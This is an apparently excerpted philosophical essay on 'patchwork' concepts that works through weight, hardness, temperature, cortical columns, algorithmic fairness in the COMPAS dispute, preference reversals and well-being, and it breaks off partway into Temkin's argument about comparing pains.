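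People can't follow rules for crossing a boundary between patches if they don't know the boundary exists. Suppose a drug's dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and software on the space station calculates it from a field labelled "weight". If the field contains the astronaut's mass, 70 kilograms, the software gives 700 milligrams. If it contains her scale reading, which is zero in orbit, the software gives a dose of zero, and a doctor will notice. But if it contains the gravitational pull on her, 610 newtons, and the software divides this by 9.8 as it would on the ground, the result is about 620 milligrams. That dose is wrong but plausible, and nobody has derived an absurdity. Such errors are hardest to notice when patches nearly agree.

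One precaution is to accept only what follows whichever of the conflicting sources is right. Suppose that according to one report a tank is full and its valve is open, and according to another the tank is not full and its pump is running. A typical paraconsistent logic would let us infer that the valve is open and that the pump is running. A *sceptical* reasoner, who takes this precaution, would infer only that the valve is open or the pump is running. *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (2024) suggests that the more permissive approach can be acceptable for scientific theories of different domains, but that the sceptical one seems better for computer systems that have to act on their information.

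A sceptical program might not calculate a dose if it had both of the astronaut's weights. If it had only the gravitational pull, it would detect no problem, because one figure doesn't contradict a dosing rule. Its designers would have to know that "weight" has several meanings before they could program it to ask which one the figure represents.

None of these proposals deals with value words. But if "better" is also a patchwork, anyone who fits a single utility function to a town's judgements pools patches in the same way, and the residents may be unable to say which notion of "better" they used in each judgement.

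## When to keep, split or unify a patchwork

People need rules for carrying conclusions between patches only if the patches are real. When two tests for a word give different results, both may be measuring a single property, one of them badly, in which case people should fix that test. Or the word may have several related meanings, as many words do, and speakers need only make clear which one they intend. Or it may combine several concepts that would cause less trouble under separate names. Conflicting results are compatible with all three diagnoses, so we need other evidence to choose among them.

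### Several meanings

Linguists call a word with several related senses *polysemous*. *Polysemy and Philosophy* (Liu 2025) gives "hard", "healthy" and "run" as typical examples. Unlike "here", a polysemous word has a limited set of senses that speakers have settled by convention.

*Zeugma*, the odd effect of using a word in two senses at once, is a traditional sign that the word has changed sense, but we cannot use it to tell how many properties lie behind a word. "The chicken is chirpy and delicious" sounds wrong because the first adjective describes a bird and the second describes meat. "The rail and the tyre are both hard" sounds fine, which might suggest that "hard" has one sense for steel and rubber. But people also accept "The book is interesting but weighs two kilos", where the text is interesting and the paper is heavy. Liu contrasts a school that caught fire when celebrating its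 students' graduation, which sounds acceptable, with one that caught fire when visiting a museum, which doesn't, although both sentences seem to involve the same two senses, the building and its people.

Haueis agrees that patchwork concepts are polysemous and asks whether scientists should tolerate them, which their polysemy alone doesn't settle.

### Separate names

Taylor and Vickers (2016), in *Conceptual fragmentation and the rise of eliminativism*, discuss terms that people widely assumed to have one meaning but turned out to have several. None of these meanings is privileged, and different ones suit different theoretical uses. The paper lists twenty such terms or candidates, including "species", "memory" and "scientific method".

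"Acid" is one of the clearest examples of a patchwork concept. Under the oldest of its three modern definitions, an acid releases hydrogen ions in water. Under the second, it gives a hydrogen ion to another substance, with or without water. Under the third, it accepts a pair of electrons. Boron trifluoride contains no hydrogen, so it is an acid only under the third definition. Chemists no longer argue about which definition is correct.

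Taylor and Vickers describe how a word's meaning becomes a patchwork. People first look for a definition that covers all the clear cases and nothing else, but nearly every attempt meets a counterexample. Defining a bachelor as an unmarried man, for example, makes the Pope a bachelor. People then start judging definitions by their usefulness, and find that more than one is useful. On one account of scientific explanation, we explain a fact by deducing it from a law of nature and other facts. That works when we deduce the length of a shadow from the height of a flagpole. But we can also deduce the pole's height from its shadow, which doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. An account based on causes deals better with this case, though it may have trouble elsewhere. A definition can still be useful for the cases that prompted it, even if it fails as a general theory.

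Taylor and Vickers expect many more terms to fragment, partly because so many already have. Their list is weak evidence for this, since they chose the terms because they had fragmented, or might have. A fair sample would also include terms that people once measured in conflicting ways and later unified.

*Eliminativists* think we should sometimes drop a fragmented term and keep only its more precise parts. Edouard Machery proposed dropping even the term "concept" from cognitive science, and Löhr (2023), in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, reports much opposition to the proposal. Some critics deny that there are fragments to separate. In *Why Concepts Should Not Be Pluralized or Eliminated*, Kwong (2014) says eliminativists assume that a person can have several distinct concepts of one category, and he challenges that assumption. For example, a person might have one concept of dogs that summarizes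 their typical features and another made up of memories of particular dogs.

Dropping a word for this reason differs from denying that it refers to anything. Chemists dropped "phlogiston" because no such substance exists, whereas psychologists who would drop "memory" think it covers too many different real things. Ramsey, in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, finds it ironic that people who object to putting different things under one label call both positions eliminativism.

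Taylor and Vickers think that whether to drop a fragmented term depends on both the term and the debate in which people use it.

### How temperature became one property

The physicist Percy Bridgman, who worked at pressures that broke existing gauges, argued in the 1920s that the meaning of a physical term depends on the operations used to measure it. If operations alone determined meaning, every instrument would have its own concept, and mercury and gas thermometers would measure different things. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that scientists would then have an unmanageable number of concepts and no way to combine their findings.

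Early thermometers disagreed. Suppose one maker fills a glass tube with mercury and another uses water. Each marks 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, and divides the space between into equal degrees. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the water thermometer reads only about 28, because water expands less per degree when it is cool. The disagreement is worse near freezing, because water contracts as it warms from 0 to 4 degrees, so the water thermometer's reading would fall as its surroundings got warmer.

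The philosopher Hasok Chang, who has studied the history of thermometers, gives two criteria for when a new way of measuring continues an old concept. The old and new instruments must agree numerically wherever their ranges overlap, and the usual causal assumptions must still hold, so that heating raises the reading and cooling lowers it. Below 4 degrees the water thermometer fails the second criterion. Above 4 degrees it puts baths in the same order as a mercury thermometer, so a conversion table (in which 28 becomes 50, for example) makes the two agree.

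In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, which were far too hot for mercury thermometers, so he recorded how much small pieces of clay shrank in them. His clay's range did not overlap with mercury's, so he linked the two through the expansion of a piece of silver. Hotter fires shrank the clay more, as Chang's second criterion requires, but Wedgwood's numbers were badly wrong. By his conversion, cast iron melted at almost 18,000 degrees Fahrenheit, when the true figure is a little over 2,000. Later investigators used platinum and air, among other things, and got much lower figures that roughly agreed with one another. They gave up Wedgwood's scale rather than recognise a separate "clay temperature".

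In 1854 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature without reference to any particular substance. A heat engine takes an amount of heat Q₁ from a hot body and passes a smaller amount Q₂ to a cold one. For an ideal engine, the ratio of the two amounts depends only on the temperatures of the bodies, so Thomson could set

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

The ratio of the temperature of boiling water to that of melting ice is 1.366. If the two are 100 degrees apart, ice melts at 100/0.366, or 273 degrees, and water boils at 373. No one can build an ideal engine, but physicists could work out how far real gas thermometers departed from this scale and correct them.

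Temperature could be unified because heat flows from a hotter body to a colder one whatever they are made of. If two bodies each exchange no heat with a third, they exchange none with each other. Putting bodies in contact therefore ranks them consistently, and we can check any thermometer against that ranking.

Hardness has no such ranking. Knowing which of two samples scratches the other doesn't tell us which will dent more or wear faster. An indenter and a durometer meet Chang's first criterion on nylon, but an indenter and a sand wheel fail it on tool steel. The second criterion fails too, since quenching makes a steel much harder to dent but barely changes its stiffness. Better instruments would not remove the disagreement, because neither instrument is wrong.

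Even temperature is a single property only in matter that has reached thermal equilibrium. In a lit fluorescent lamp, the electrons have a temperature of about 11,000 kelvin, while the gas around them is at about 40 degrees Celsius. Physicists therefore distinguish the electron temperature from the gas temperature.

### When each patch is sound

When no single property underlies all the uses of a word, we still have to decide whether the patches are good enough to keep. Haueis gives three conditions. The techniques must produce reliable results, the domains must be homogeneous, and the properties must be significant, meaning that they help describe, classify or explain how things in the domain behave.

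A patch can meet some of these conditions and fail others. If someone presses a heavy indenter into a thin layer of chromium on soft steel, the reading may be repeatable, but it reflects both metals in unknown proportions, because the sample is not homogeneous in the way the test requires. Nineteenth-century phrenologists measured bumps on people's skulls to learn about their characters. Their technique could have been reliable and their domain of adult skulls homogeneous, but the property was not significant, because the shape of the skull explains nothing about whether someone is generous or brave.

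These conditions apply to one patch at a time, so they can't show that several patches belong to one concept. Both meanings of "bank" would meet them, though they are separate concepts. A shared reasoning strategy can connect patches into one concept, as it does for "homology".

In *Theoretical concepts as goal-derived concepts*, De Benedetto (2024) looks for the connection in people's goals. He argues that philosophers long treated scientific concepts as if they were like "dog" or "tree", whose members share stable features. He thinks "force", "gene" and "hardness" are more like "things to take on vacation". A passport, a swimsuit and a paperback have little in common apart from their use on the trip, and someone going skiing would pack differently. This explains why gear makers and tyre makers test hardness differently. But goals alone connect things only loosely. We can infer almost nothing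 about an object just from its being on someone's packing list, whereas if a material is hard, we can at least infer that it resists some kind of damage.

### When scientists give up on a word

In *Conceptual Patchworks and Conceptual Housekeeping*, Novick and Haueis (2021) study two cases in which scientists themselves judged that a patchwork concept had gone too far and took steps to clean it up. They conclude that a concept's structure alone doesn't show whether the concept has failed, because that depends on the context. They also think scientists should tolerate complicated concepts by default.

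The history of "sequence homology" supports the first conclusion, since the concept had the same structure when biologists gave it up as when they relied on it. In 1977, for example, Carl Woese used molecular comparisons to show that a group of microbes now called archaea was a separate domain of life.

The decline of "cortical column" was less tidy. Around 1980, leading neuroscientists believed that the mammalian cortex was built from one repeated unit, with features at three scales. Minicolumns were strands of cells 30 to 80 thousandths of a millimetre wide, with stronger connections up and down than sideways. Columns were about half a millimetre wide and contained cells that responded alike. Hypercolumns were a millimetre or two across, and the responses within them ran through a regular sequence, such as every angle at which a line can tilt. The theory required all three features to occur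 together everywhere in the cortex.

*The Death of the Cortical Column?* (Haueis 2020) traces how this picture failed as neuroscientists tried new techniques. In cats, 92 per cent of the connections within a minicolumn come from cells more than a tenth of a millimetre away, so minicolumns are not separate units. In the part of the cortex that first handles sound, cells in the same column combined the signals from the two ears in different ways. In an area that responds to motion, the supposedly regular sequence ranged from perfect to chaotic. Columns also varied between and within species. Rats and squirrels have cells that respond to the angle of a line, but these cells do not form columns. About 30 per cent of the squirrel monkeys examined lacked the bands of cells that favour one eye.

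Haueis therefore replaces the "and" that joined the three features with "or". We can make the same change for the astronaut's conflicting weights, and the drawback is similar in both cases. A neuroscientist who finds one feature can no longer infer the other two, even though that inference was the point of looking for a building block.

Eliminativists would go further and replace "column" with narrower terms such as "hypercolumn" and "minicolumn". Haueis reports Taylor and Vickers' warning that a term with many uses invites miscommunication, and that people may argue pointlessly when a conclusion depends on what the term means. He replies that neuroscientists learn in training which techniques detect which kind of column, and in which areas. He also thinks the argument over what columns do was worth having, because it exposed the mistake of treating them as the cortex's basic building block.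 Researchers also use the narrower terms loosely, so the same confusion could arise over "hypercolumn".

Taylor and Vickers call elimination "fool-proof", since nobody can misunderstand a word that nobody uses. Trained neuroscientists extended "column" to the whisker barrels of mice, which many later thought was a mistake, so training is an imperfect safeguard. It gives no protection with everyday words, which people use without training. But Haueis seems right that elimination has a drawback, because the relations between patches can be informative. For example, a neuroscientist can find a column by inserting an electrode straight down, and a hypercolumn by inserting it at a slant. Haueis would accept elimination if no such relations held.

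He suggests that "cortical column" has instead gone into *retirement*. Neuroscientists no longer have to describe the cortex in terms of columns, but the concept is still useful for other purposes. In 2008, for example, researchers used the known columns of the human visual cortex to check that a brain scanner could show details a millimetre across.

According to Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, scientists should retire a concept if it keeps failing at its central purpose even after they improve their methods. They should replace it only if the purpose is still worth pursuing and the new concept avoids the old problems. One candidate to replace the column is the "canonical microcircuit", a standard pattern of connections between cells that excite and cells that inhibit one another. It has no fixed edges, and its cells need not respond alike, so it avoids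 two of the column's problems. Whether the pattern occurs in all mammals is still an open question. Neuroscientists who doubt that the cortex has a common building block don't need a replacement for the column.

A newer meaning doesn't always make an older one obsolete. Neuroscientists rank brain areas in a "hierarchy" either by how abstract their information is or by how much they influence the rest of the network. The visual area V4 is in the middle of the first ranking and near the top of the second. Haueis and Margulies think researchers could treat the newer meaning as adding detail to the older one, choose between them, or keep both for different purposes. V4's different positions in the two rankings make the first option difficult, at least for that area.

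### Four questions to ask about a word

Chang's criteria, Haueis's conditions and the idea of a shared strategy suggest four questions to ask when a word has more than one test.

Tests that agree where they overlap may measure one property, but they may also agree only because the cases were chosen too narrowly. Mass and gravitational pull, for example, rank suitcases the same way at any one spot, but can rank them differently when the suitcases are in different places. It is therefore worth looking for cases where the tests would disagree.

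Two tests can be calibrated to each other if they rank things in the same order. If they rank some pair in opposite orders, either one of the readings is wrong or the tests measure different properties.

Whether to keep a test depends on whether it tracks something on its own. A Brinell number helps predict when a bar will break, and a wear test helps predict how long a chute will last. People should drop a test like the phrenologists' even if it agrees with other tests, since they could not have learned anything about character from it.

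If one reasoning strategy links the tests for a word, there is a reason to keep the word, provided people say which test they used when it matters. If no strategy links them, separate names are usually better.

| Word | Do the tests agree? | Can people calibrate them? | Does each track something? | Does one strategy link them? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Not at first | Yes, for matter that has settled | Yes, the same property | Yes | Unify |
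| Weight | At one spot on the ground | Not across different places | Yes, different properties | Yes | Keep the word and say which notion |
| Hardness | For some materials | Only some of them | Yes, different properties | Yes | Keep the word and name the test |
| Cortical column | In a few areas of the brain | Rarely | Several do | Yes, but it found no building block | Retire |
| Bank | They don't overlap | No | Yes | No | Treat as two words |

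The answers can change as techniques improve, as they did for "sequence homology".

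## Fairness, preference and well-being: value words that have been measured

Brandom suggested that any descriptive concept will turn out to be a patchwork if people push it hard enough, typically by treating it as a quantity and building machines to measure it. But he thinks any broad answer has to be more convincing than a much narrower one, that Wilson's patches are only a by-product of using smooth equations to describe a world made of atoms. If the narrower answer is right, we should not expect patches where nobody uses such equations.

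Fairness, preference and well-being make a good test because people have tried hard to measure them without physics to guide them. Statisticians have written formulas for fair predictions, psychologists have asked people to choose and price gambles, and social scientists have designed questionnaires about well-being. However, the words Brandom discusses describe things, while these words also evaluate them. None of the studies below presents its word as a patchwork in Wilson's sense, so the comparison extends Wilson's account beyond what he has claimed. For each word, we can ask whether its tests agree, whether people can calibrate them to each other, whether each test tracks something, and whether one strategy links them.

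### Fairness: the COMPAS dispute

Courts in parts of the United States use a tool called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, based on answers to questions on topics such as past arrests, friends and family, work, housing and drug use. None of the questions are about race. Officials use the scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole.

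In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among people who reoffended, it had rated black defendants low-risk about half as often as white defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black people.

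Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for black and white defendants, since about the same share of those rated high-risk in each group went on to reoffend. Other researchers found that the same was true at each risk score.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants and confirmed both sets of findings. The difference in errors remained at the higher cutoff for "high-risk" that some critics of ProPublica preferred. The two sides largely agreed about what the tool had done but disagreed about which facts made it fair or unfair.

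### Why the tests cannot agree

Suppose a tool flags people as likely to reoffend, and we use it on two groups of 2,000 people each. The *base rate*, the share of people who will reoffend, is 50 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B. We require the tool to be equally reliable in both groups, so that 80 per cent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. We also require it to miss the same share of reoffenders in both, 30 per cent.

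| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 1,000 | 400 |
| People who will not | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags (70 per cent of them) | 700 | 280 |
| Everyone it flags, if 80 per cent of them reoffend | 875 | 350 |
| People it flags wrongly | 175 | 70 |
| Share of non-reoffenders it flags | 17.5% | 4.4% |

A person who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to get a flag in group A as in group B. The programmers could not have avoided this, because every number in the table follows from the base rates and our two requirements. Chouldechova gives the general formula:

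FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the ratio of the groups' false-positive rates equals the ratio of their odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p). In our example, the odds are 1 and ¼. In Broward County, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so any tool with equal PPV and FNR for both groups would have flagged black non-reoffenders at about 1.6 times the rate of white ones.

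We could instead require the tool to make errors at the same rates in both groups. Suppose that in each group it flags 70 per cent of reoffenders and 10 per cent of everyone else. It then flags 800 people in group A, of whom 87.5 per cent reoffend, and 440 in group B, of whom 64 per cent do. A judge who knew this would have reason to treat flagged people from the two groups differently, because those in group B are much less likely to reoffend.

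If a flag raises a sentence from 2 months to 12, these differences mean that people in the table who will not reoffend serve 3.75 months on average in group A and about 2.4 in group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that assign probabilities. The first of their three conditions, *calibration*, requires that in each group, 30 per cent of the people who score 0.3 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The other two require that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too.

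A few lines of algebra show the conflict. If a tool is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of its non-reoffenders and y that of its reoffenders. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p

and so

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, x has to equal both 1 − y and a quarter of 1 − y. This is possible only if x and 1 − y are both zero, which means that every reoffender has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0. All three conditions can therefore hold together only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to human judges who estimate risks as well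 as to computer programs.

The recorded base rates may be misleading, because studies usually count new arrests. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in recorded rates comes from policing. Better records might then reduce the conflict, but they would remove it only if the true rates were equal.

### Which conditions fairness requires

Some of the fairness conditions that cannot all hold together may be unnecessary. The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, examines eleven proposed conditions and argues that at most one, calibration, is necessary for fairness.

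His argument uses a case that seems to contain no unfairness. Each person receives a coin at random, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into room A or B. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the label is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better.

Suppose 12 people in room A have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as their labels suggest, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the algorithm wrongly predicts heads for 3 of the 10 people who get tails in room A, and for 4 of the 10 in room B. It wrongly predicts tails for 1 of the 10 people who get heads in room A, and for 4 of the 10 in room B. Its predictions of heads are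 right 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B.

The algorithm fails ten of the eleven conditions, including ProPublica's test and Northpointe's, without being unfair to anyone. It meets the remaining condition, calibration. Hedden gives the further reason that, without calibration, the same score would be stronger evidence about members of one group than about members of another.

Hedden has shown that no condition among the ten holds in every case of fairness. On the classical picture, this removes them from the meaning of "fair". But a patch has a limited domain, and a case outside that domain doesn't refute it. Brinell's formula gives an absurd result for rubber, yet engineers keep using it for steel. Likewise, it may be right to demand equal error rates of a court but pointless to demand them of a coin-predicting algorithm. Hedden acknowledges that his example is unrealistic, since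 the rooms don't affect which coins people get, while race affects many of the features that risk tools use. In *People are not coins* (2023), Hertweck summarises a reply to Hedden in which she and three colleagues argue that morally distinct kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints.

Hedden could answer that a court's unfairness lies in the society around it, or in what judges do with the scores, and that we should correct it there. He accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness and denies only that they constitute it. This is a coherent way to use "unfairness", much as a metallurgist can reserve "hardness" for resistance to indentation, but it doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

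Even Hedden's shorter list can produce conflicts. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of landing heads and every coin in room B has a 0.3 chance. We can make calibrated predictions only by using the room each person is in, but many people think a fair algorithm should ignore group membership. Hedden would drop that requirement.

### Whether "fair" is a patchwork

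When base rates differ, the tests rank tools in opposite orders. The tool in the table is better by the test of equal reliability, and the tool with equal error rates is better by the test of equal errors. No conversion between the tests can remove that disagreement. Engineers discovered by experiment that indenters and sand wheels can disagree, but simple arithmetic is enough to prove that these fairness tests must disagree when base rates differ.

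Each test also measures something that matters to someone. Equal reliability matters to a judge, who has to decide how to interpret a flag. Equal false-positive rates matter to defendants who will not reoffend, since false positives harm them. Another test, *statistical parity*, requires the tool to flag the same share of each group. Chouldechova considers it suitable for hiring or university admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. Even a tool that predicted perfectly would fail this test if the groups had different base rates.

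The tests also seem to share a strategy. Each test compares people who are alike in some relevant way, to see whether the tool treats them alike regardless of their group. For calibration, these are people with the same score, and for error rates, they are people who go on to do the same thing. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that their three conditions all seem to be variants of one goal, that a tool's estimates should be equally effective for every group.

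By these standards, "fair", as applied to predictions, looks very much like a patchwork concept. It resembles "weight" more than "hardness", because several of its notions apply to the same case at once. A physicist can end confusion about weight by saying which notion she means. The two sides of the COMPAS dispute said which notion of fairness they meant, but they still disagreed about whether courts should use the tool.

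### Preference: choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Economists usually assume that a person's choices and prices reveal the same preferences. If she prefers one bet to another, she should choose it when offered both and also put a higher price on it. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic suspected that people often do one without the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets like these:

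- A safe bet gives 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and 1 in 36 of losing 100.
- A long shot gives 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and 25 in 36 of losing 150.

The bets are worth almost the same on average, 386 and 385 points.

In their first experiment, 173 male students chose which bet they would rather play in each of several pairs. After about an hour of other work, they stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In the six pairs that Lichtenstein and Slovic analysed in detail, the students chose the safe bet 51 per cent of the time, but in about five sixths of those cases they later put a higher price on the long shot. Students who had chosen the long shot priced the safe bet higher only about 6 per cent of the time.

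These students had only imagined the bets, so in another experiment 14 students played for real money, with a roulette wheel settling the bets. Each made every choice and set every price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. They still priced the long shot higher in 56 per cent of the cases in which they had chosen the safe bet. The sample was small, but the pattern was the same as in the first experiment.

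Anyone with such preferences could lose money repeatedly. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic released, one student saw the pair of bets above three times. Each time, he chose the safe bet and priced it at 400 points. He priced the long shot at 500, then 650, and finally 550. If he bought the long shot for 550, swapped it for the safe bet he preferred and sold that for 400, he would end with neither bet, as he began, but 150 points poorer.

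The experimenter interviewed eleven of the fourteen students and urged them to remove such inconsistencies. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after she explained how the inconsistencies could make them lose points. The other two refused, insisting that their answers expressed what they really felt.

### Slips, bad measurements or two preferences

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether the students could have had a single preference and simply been careless. In their model, each person has one true preference but sometimes reports it wrongly, and the chance of a slip can differ between choosing and pricing. If p is the chance that a person truly prefers the safe bet, p(1 − p) can be calculated from the proportions observed in an experiment. It can't exceed 0.25, its value when p is ½. The three experiments gave 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, so no value of p fits.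 Even at the closest possible value, p = ½, the model predicts that reversals in the two directions are equally common, but they were far from equal. This rules out random slips of that kind, though not every more complicated account of error.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott were sceptical too. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they described their experiments as designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They varied the method, for instance by comparing people who could win real money with people who could not, but the reversals persisted. According to Collins and James (2015), James Cox and Grether made them less common in 1996. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic report that they had also found reversals in Las Vegas, including with bets that had an expected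 loss for the player.

The best explanation so far is that people judge bets differently in the two tasks. Someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win and lowers it to allow for the risk, usually by too little. When she compares two bets, she has no obvious starting point, so the chances of winning and the possible losses count for more. In a further experiment with 49 pairs, the relative size of the prizes affected the students' prices but had almost no effect on their choices, while the relative size of the losses affected choices but not prices. One student who had reversed said the tasks "gave me two different perspectives on the problem".

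Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, traced most reversals to the overpricing of long shots. That makes pricing look like a faulty instrument, comparable to Wedgwood's clay. Lichtenstein and Slovic's data support this. In their first experiment, students who set selling prices asked on average $3.56 more than the long shots were worth. Other students, asked what they would pay for such bets, priced them below their average value, and reversals were less frequent.

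But Wedgwood's critics had several independent thermometers that roughly agreed, and later physicists could compare any thermometer with the flow of heat. Nobody has such an independent check on preference. Anyone who says that people overprice long shots is treating their choices, or some other set of their judgements, as the standard. That may be right, since most of the students changed their answers when they saw the conflict, but two refused, and there was no measurement to prove them wrong.

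The evidence that "prefers" is a patchwork is therefore weaker than the evidence for "fair". Asking people to choose and asking them to set prices are both ways to find out what a person would give up to get something. But the two methods rank the same bets in opposite orders, so no conversion can reconcile them. It is still uncertain whether prices track a separate preference or only a common mistake. Until someone finds out, researchers who report what people prefer should say whether those people chose or set prices.

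### Well-being: several standards

*Is there a single concept of well-being?*, by the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova, summarises a chapter of her 2017 book *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*. A dispute between psychologists drew her to the subject. Some measured happiness by recording how people feel from moment to moment, and others by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. The two methods could give different results even for how painful a colonoscopy had been.

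Suppose a patient rates her pain each minute on a scale from 0 to 10. Her ratings are 2, 5 and 8 in a short procedure, and 2, 5, 8, 5 and 2 in a longer one. The ratings add up to 15 for the short procedure and 22 for the longer one, so the longer one is worse by that measure. But if she remembers mainly how each procedure ended, she will say that the short one was worse.

Alexandrova concluded that the psychologists were studying two different phenomena, and that the open question was how each was related to well-being. She first expected philosophers to answer it. Most of their theories belong to one of three families. In *hedonism*, well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering, and in *subjectivism*, it depends on what a person wants or values. In *objective list* theories, certain goods, such as friendship or knowledge, benefit people whether or not they want them. But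 these theories are so general that nobody can deduce from them whether a given questionnaire measures well-being. A questionnaire on the quality of life of people with diabetes, for example, covers topics that no general theory mentions.

Alexandrova argues that the meaning of "well-being" varies with the context. A development economist, a doctor and a close friend may all ask how someone is doing, but they consider different goods and set different thresholds for doing well. She allows that all these uses may share a common core.

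Different thresholds alone would not make "well-being" a patchwork. A tall child is shorter than a short basketball player, but both descriptions are about height, and everyone who measures height will put the same people in the same order. It matters more if people count different goods as well-being, because they may then rank the same people in opposite orders. Suppose one patient is healthy but lonely and another is ill but surrounded by friends. A doctor who considers only health ranks the healthy patient higher, while a friend who cares mostly about company may rank the ill patient higher.

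Alexandrova wants researchers to work with *mid-level theories* of the well-being of particular kinds of people, rather than a single general theory. Her examples in *What to expect when you are theorising well-being?* include children in care, refugees, and people who look after the chronically ill. She thinks how finely to divide people depends on the goals of a project and on whether a group is uniform enough to support generalisations. Haueis likewise requires the domain of a sound patch to be homogeneous.

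### The case for a single theory

A defender of a single theory can reply that the doctor in the example is measuring health, which is one cause or part of well-being, and the economist is measuring income or something like it. The defender can add that only someone who considers the person's whole life is judging well-being. On this view, "well-being" has one meaning, and people use it loosely when they need a quick estimate.

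This reply is plausible, and it would explain why a doctor readily admits that a healthy patient may be miserable, just as an engineer who measures hardness with a Brinell machine admits that a hard steel may wear badly. Both know that their tests leave something out. But for the reply to succeed, the defender has to say what the complete judgement consists of, and hedonists, subjectivists and objective list theorists still disagree about that.

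In *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018), the philosopher Eden Lin defends the view that the same theory of welfare is true of every being that can fare well or badly. He concedes that the opposite view is natural, given how much such beings differ, and he thinks his own view would rule out many current theories.

One of Lin's arguments, in *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, concerns theories that require mental abilities newborns lack. Suppose that an adult is doing well only if she judges that her life is going well. A newborn cannot make this judgement, so the theory is not true of him, yet he can be warm, fed and content, and so doing very well. If the theory starts to apply to him once he can judge his life, then on the day he gains this ability, before he has used it, his well-being drops to neutral, though he is as warm and content as before. Lin finds this incredible and concludes that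 the correct theory for adults must also be one that could be true of babies.

Lin's argument is strong against using one theory of well-being for babies and another for adults. If there were a sharp boundary between the theories, someone's well-being could change just because he crossed it. But Lin's argument is about what well-being is, whereas Alexandrova starts from how people assess it for different purposes. A doctor and a friend can disagree about the same adult's well-being even when his abilities haven't changed. Both philosophers could be right if faring well is a single property and the ordinary and scientific uses of "well-being" pick out different parts and signs of it.

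Gavran Miloš (2026) also criticizes Alexandrova, in *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism*, sharing some of her dissatisfaction with the traditional theories but opposing her pluralism. Gavran Miloš prefers a framework based on the *capability approach*, which assesses lives by what people are able to do and be. This framework might link the many measures by a common strategy, since researchers could ask which abilities the members of any group have. It would still need a way to compare a person who can walk but has no friends with one who has friends but cannot walk.

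Anyone who wants to measure well-being with a single number faces the same difficulty. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, Alexandrova notes that everybody agrees measurement needs a numerical scale that adequately represents the quantity, but people disagree about how to justify the scale. To put the ill patient and the lonely patient on one scale, someone would have to decide how much company makes up for how much illness. The doctor's test and the friend's test, used separately, include no such comparison.

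## Whether moral terms are patchworks

Psychologists and statisticians have designed tests for well-being and fairness, but nobody has a test for whether an act is wrong, or whether one outcome is better than another all things considered. The evidence about "wrong" and "better" comes mostly from how people judge imaginary cases, and some of those judgements are hard to reconcile. Here too, asking whether the words are patchworks goes beyond anything Wilson has claimed.

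### A circle of lives

In *Rethinking the Good*, an article on his 2012 book of the same name, Temkin (2014) describes two questions he has put to thousands of people. In the first, they choose between a pain of a certain intensity and a slightly milder pain that lasts two, three or five times as long. Temkin estimates that over 95 per cent think the shorter pain would be better.

The second question compares two very long lives, each with about fifteen mosquito bites a month. One life also contains two years of excruciating torture, which does no lasting damage and is later forgotten. The other contains no torture, but one extra bite every month. Again, over 95 per cent agree, preferring the extra bites however long the lives last.

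To see why the two answers conflict, imagine a series of lives in which the added pain gets milder but lasts longer from each life to the next. Temkin gives no figures, so suppose that torture has an intensity of 100 and one extra bite a month an intensity of about 1. Suppose also that the added pain in each life is 20 per cent milder than in the life before and lasts twice as long.

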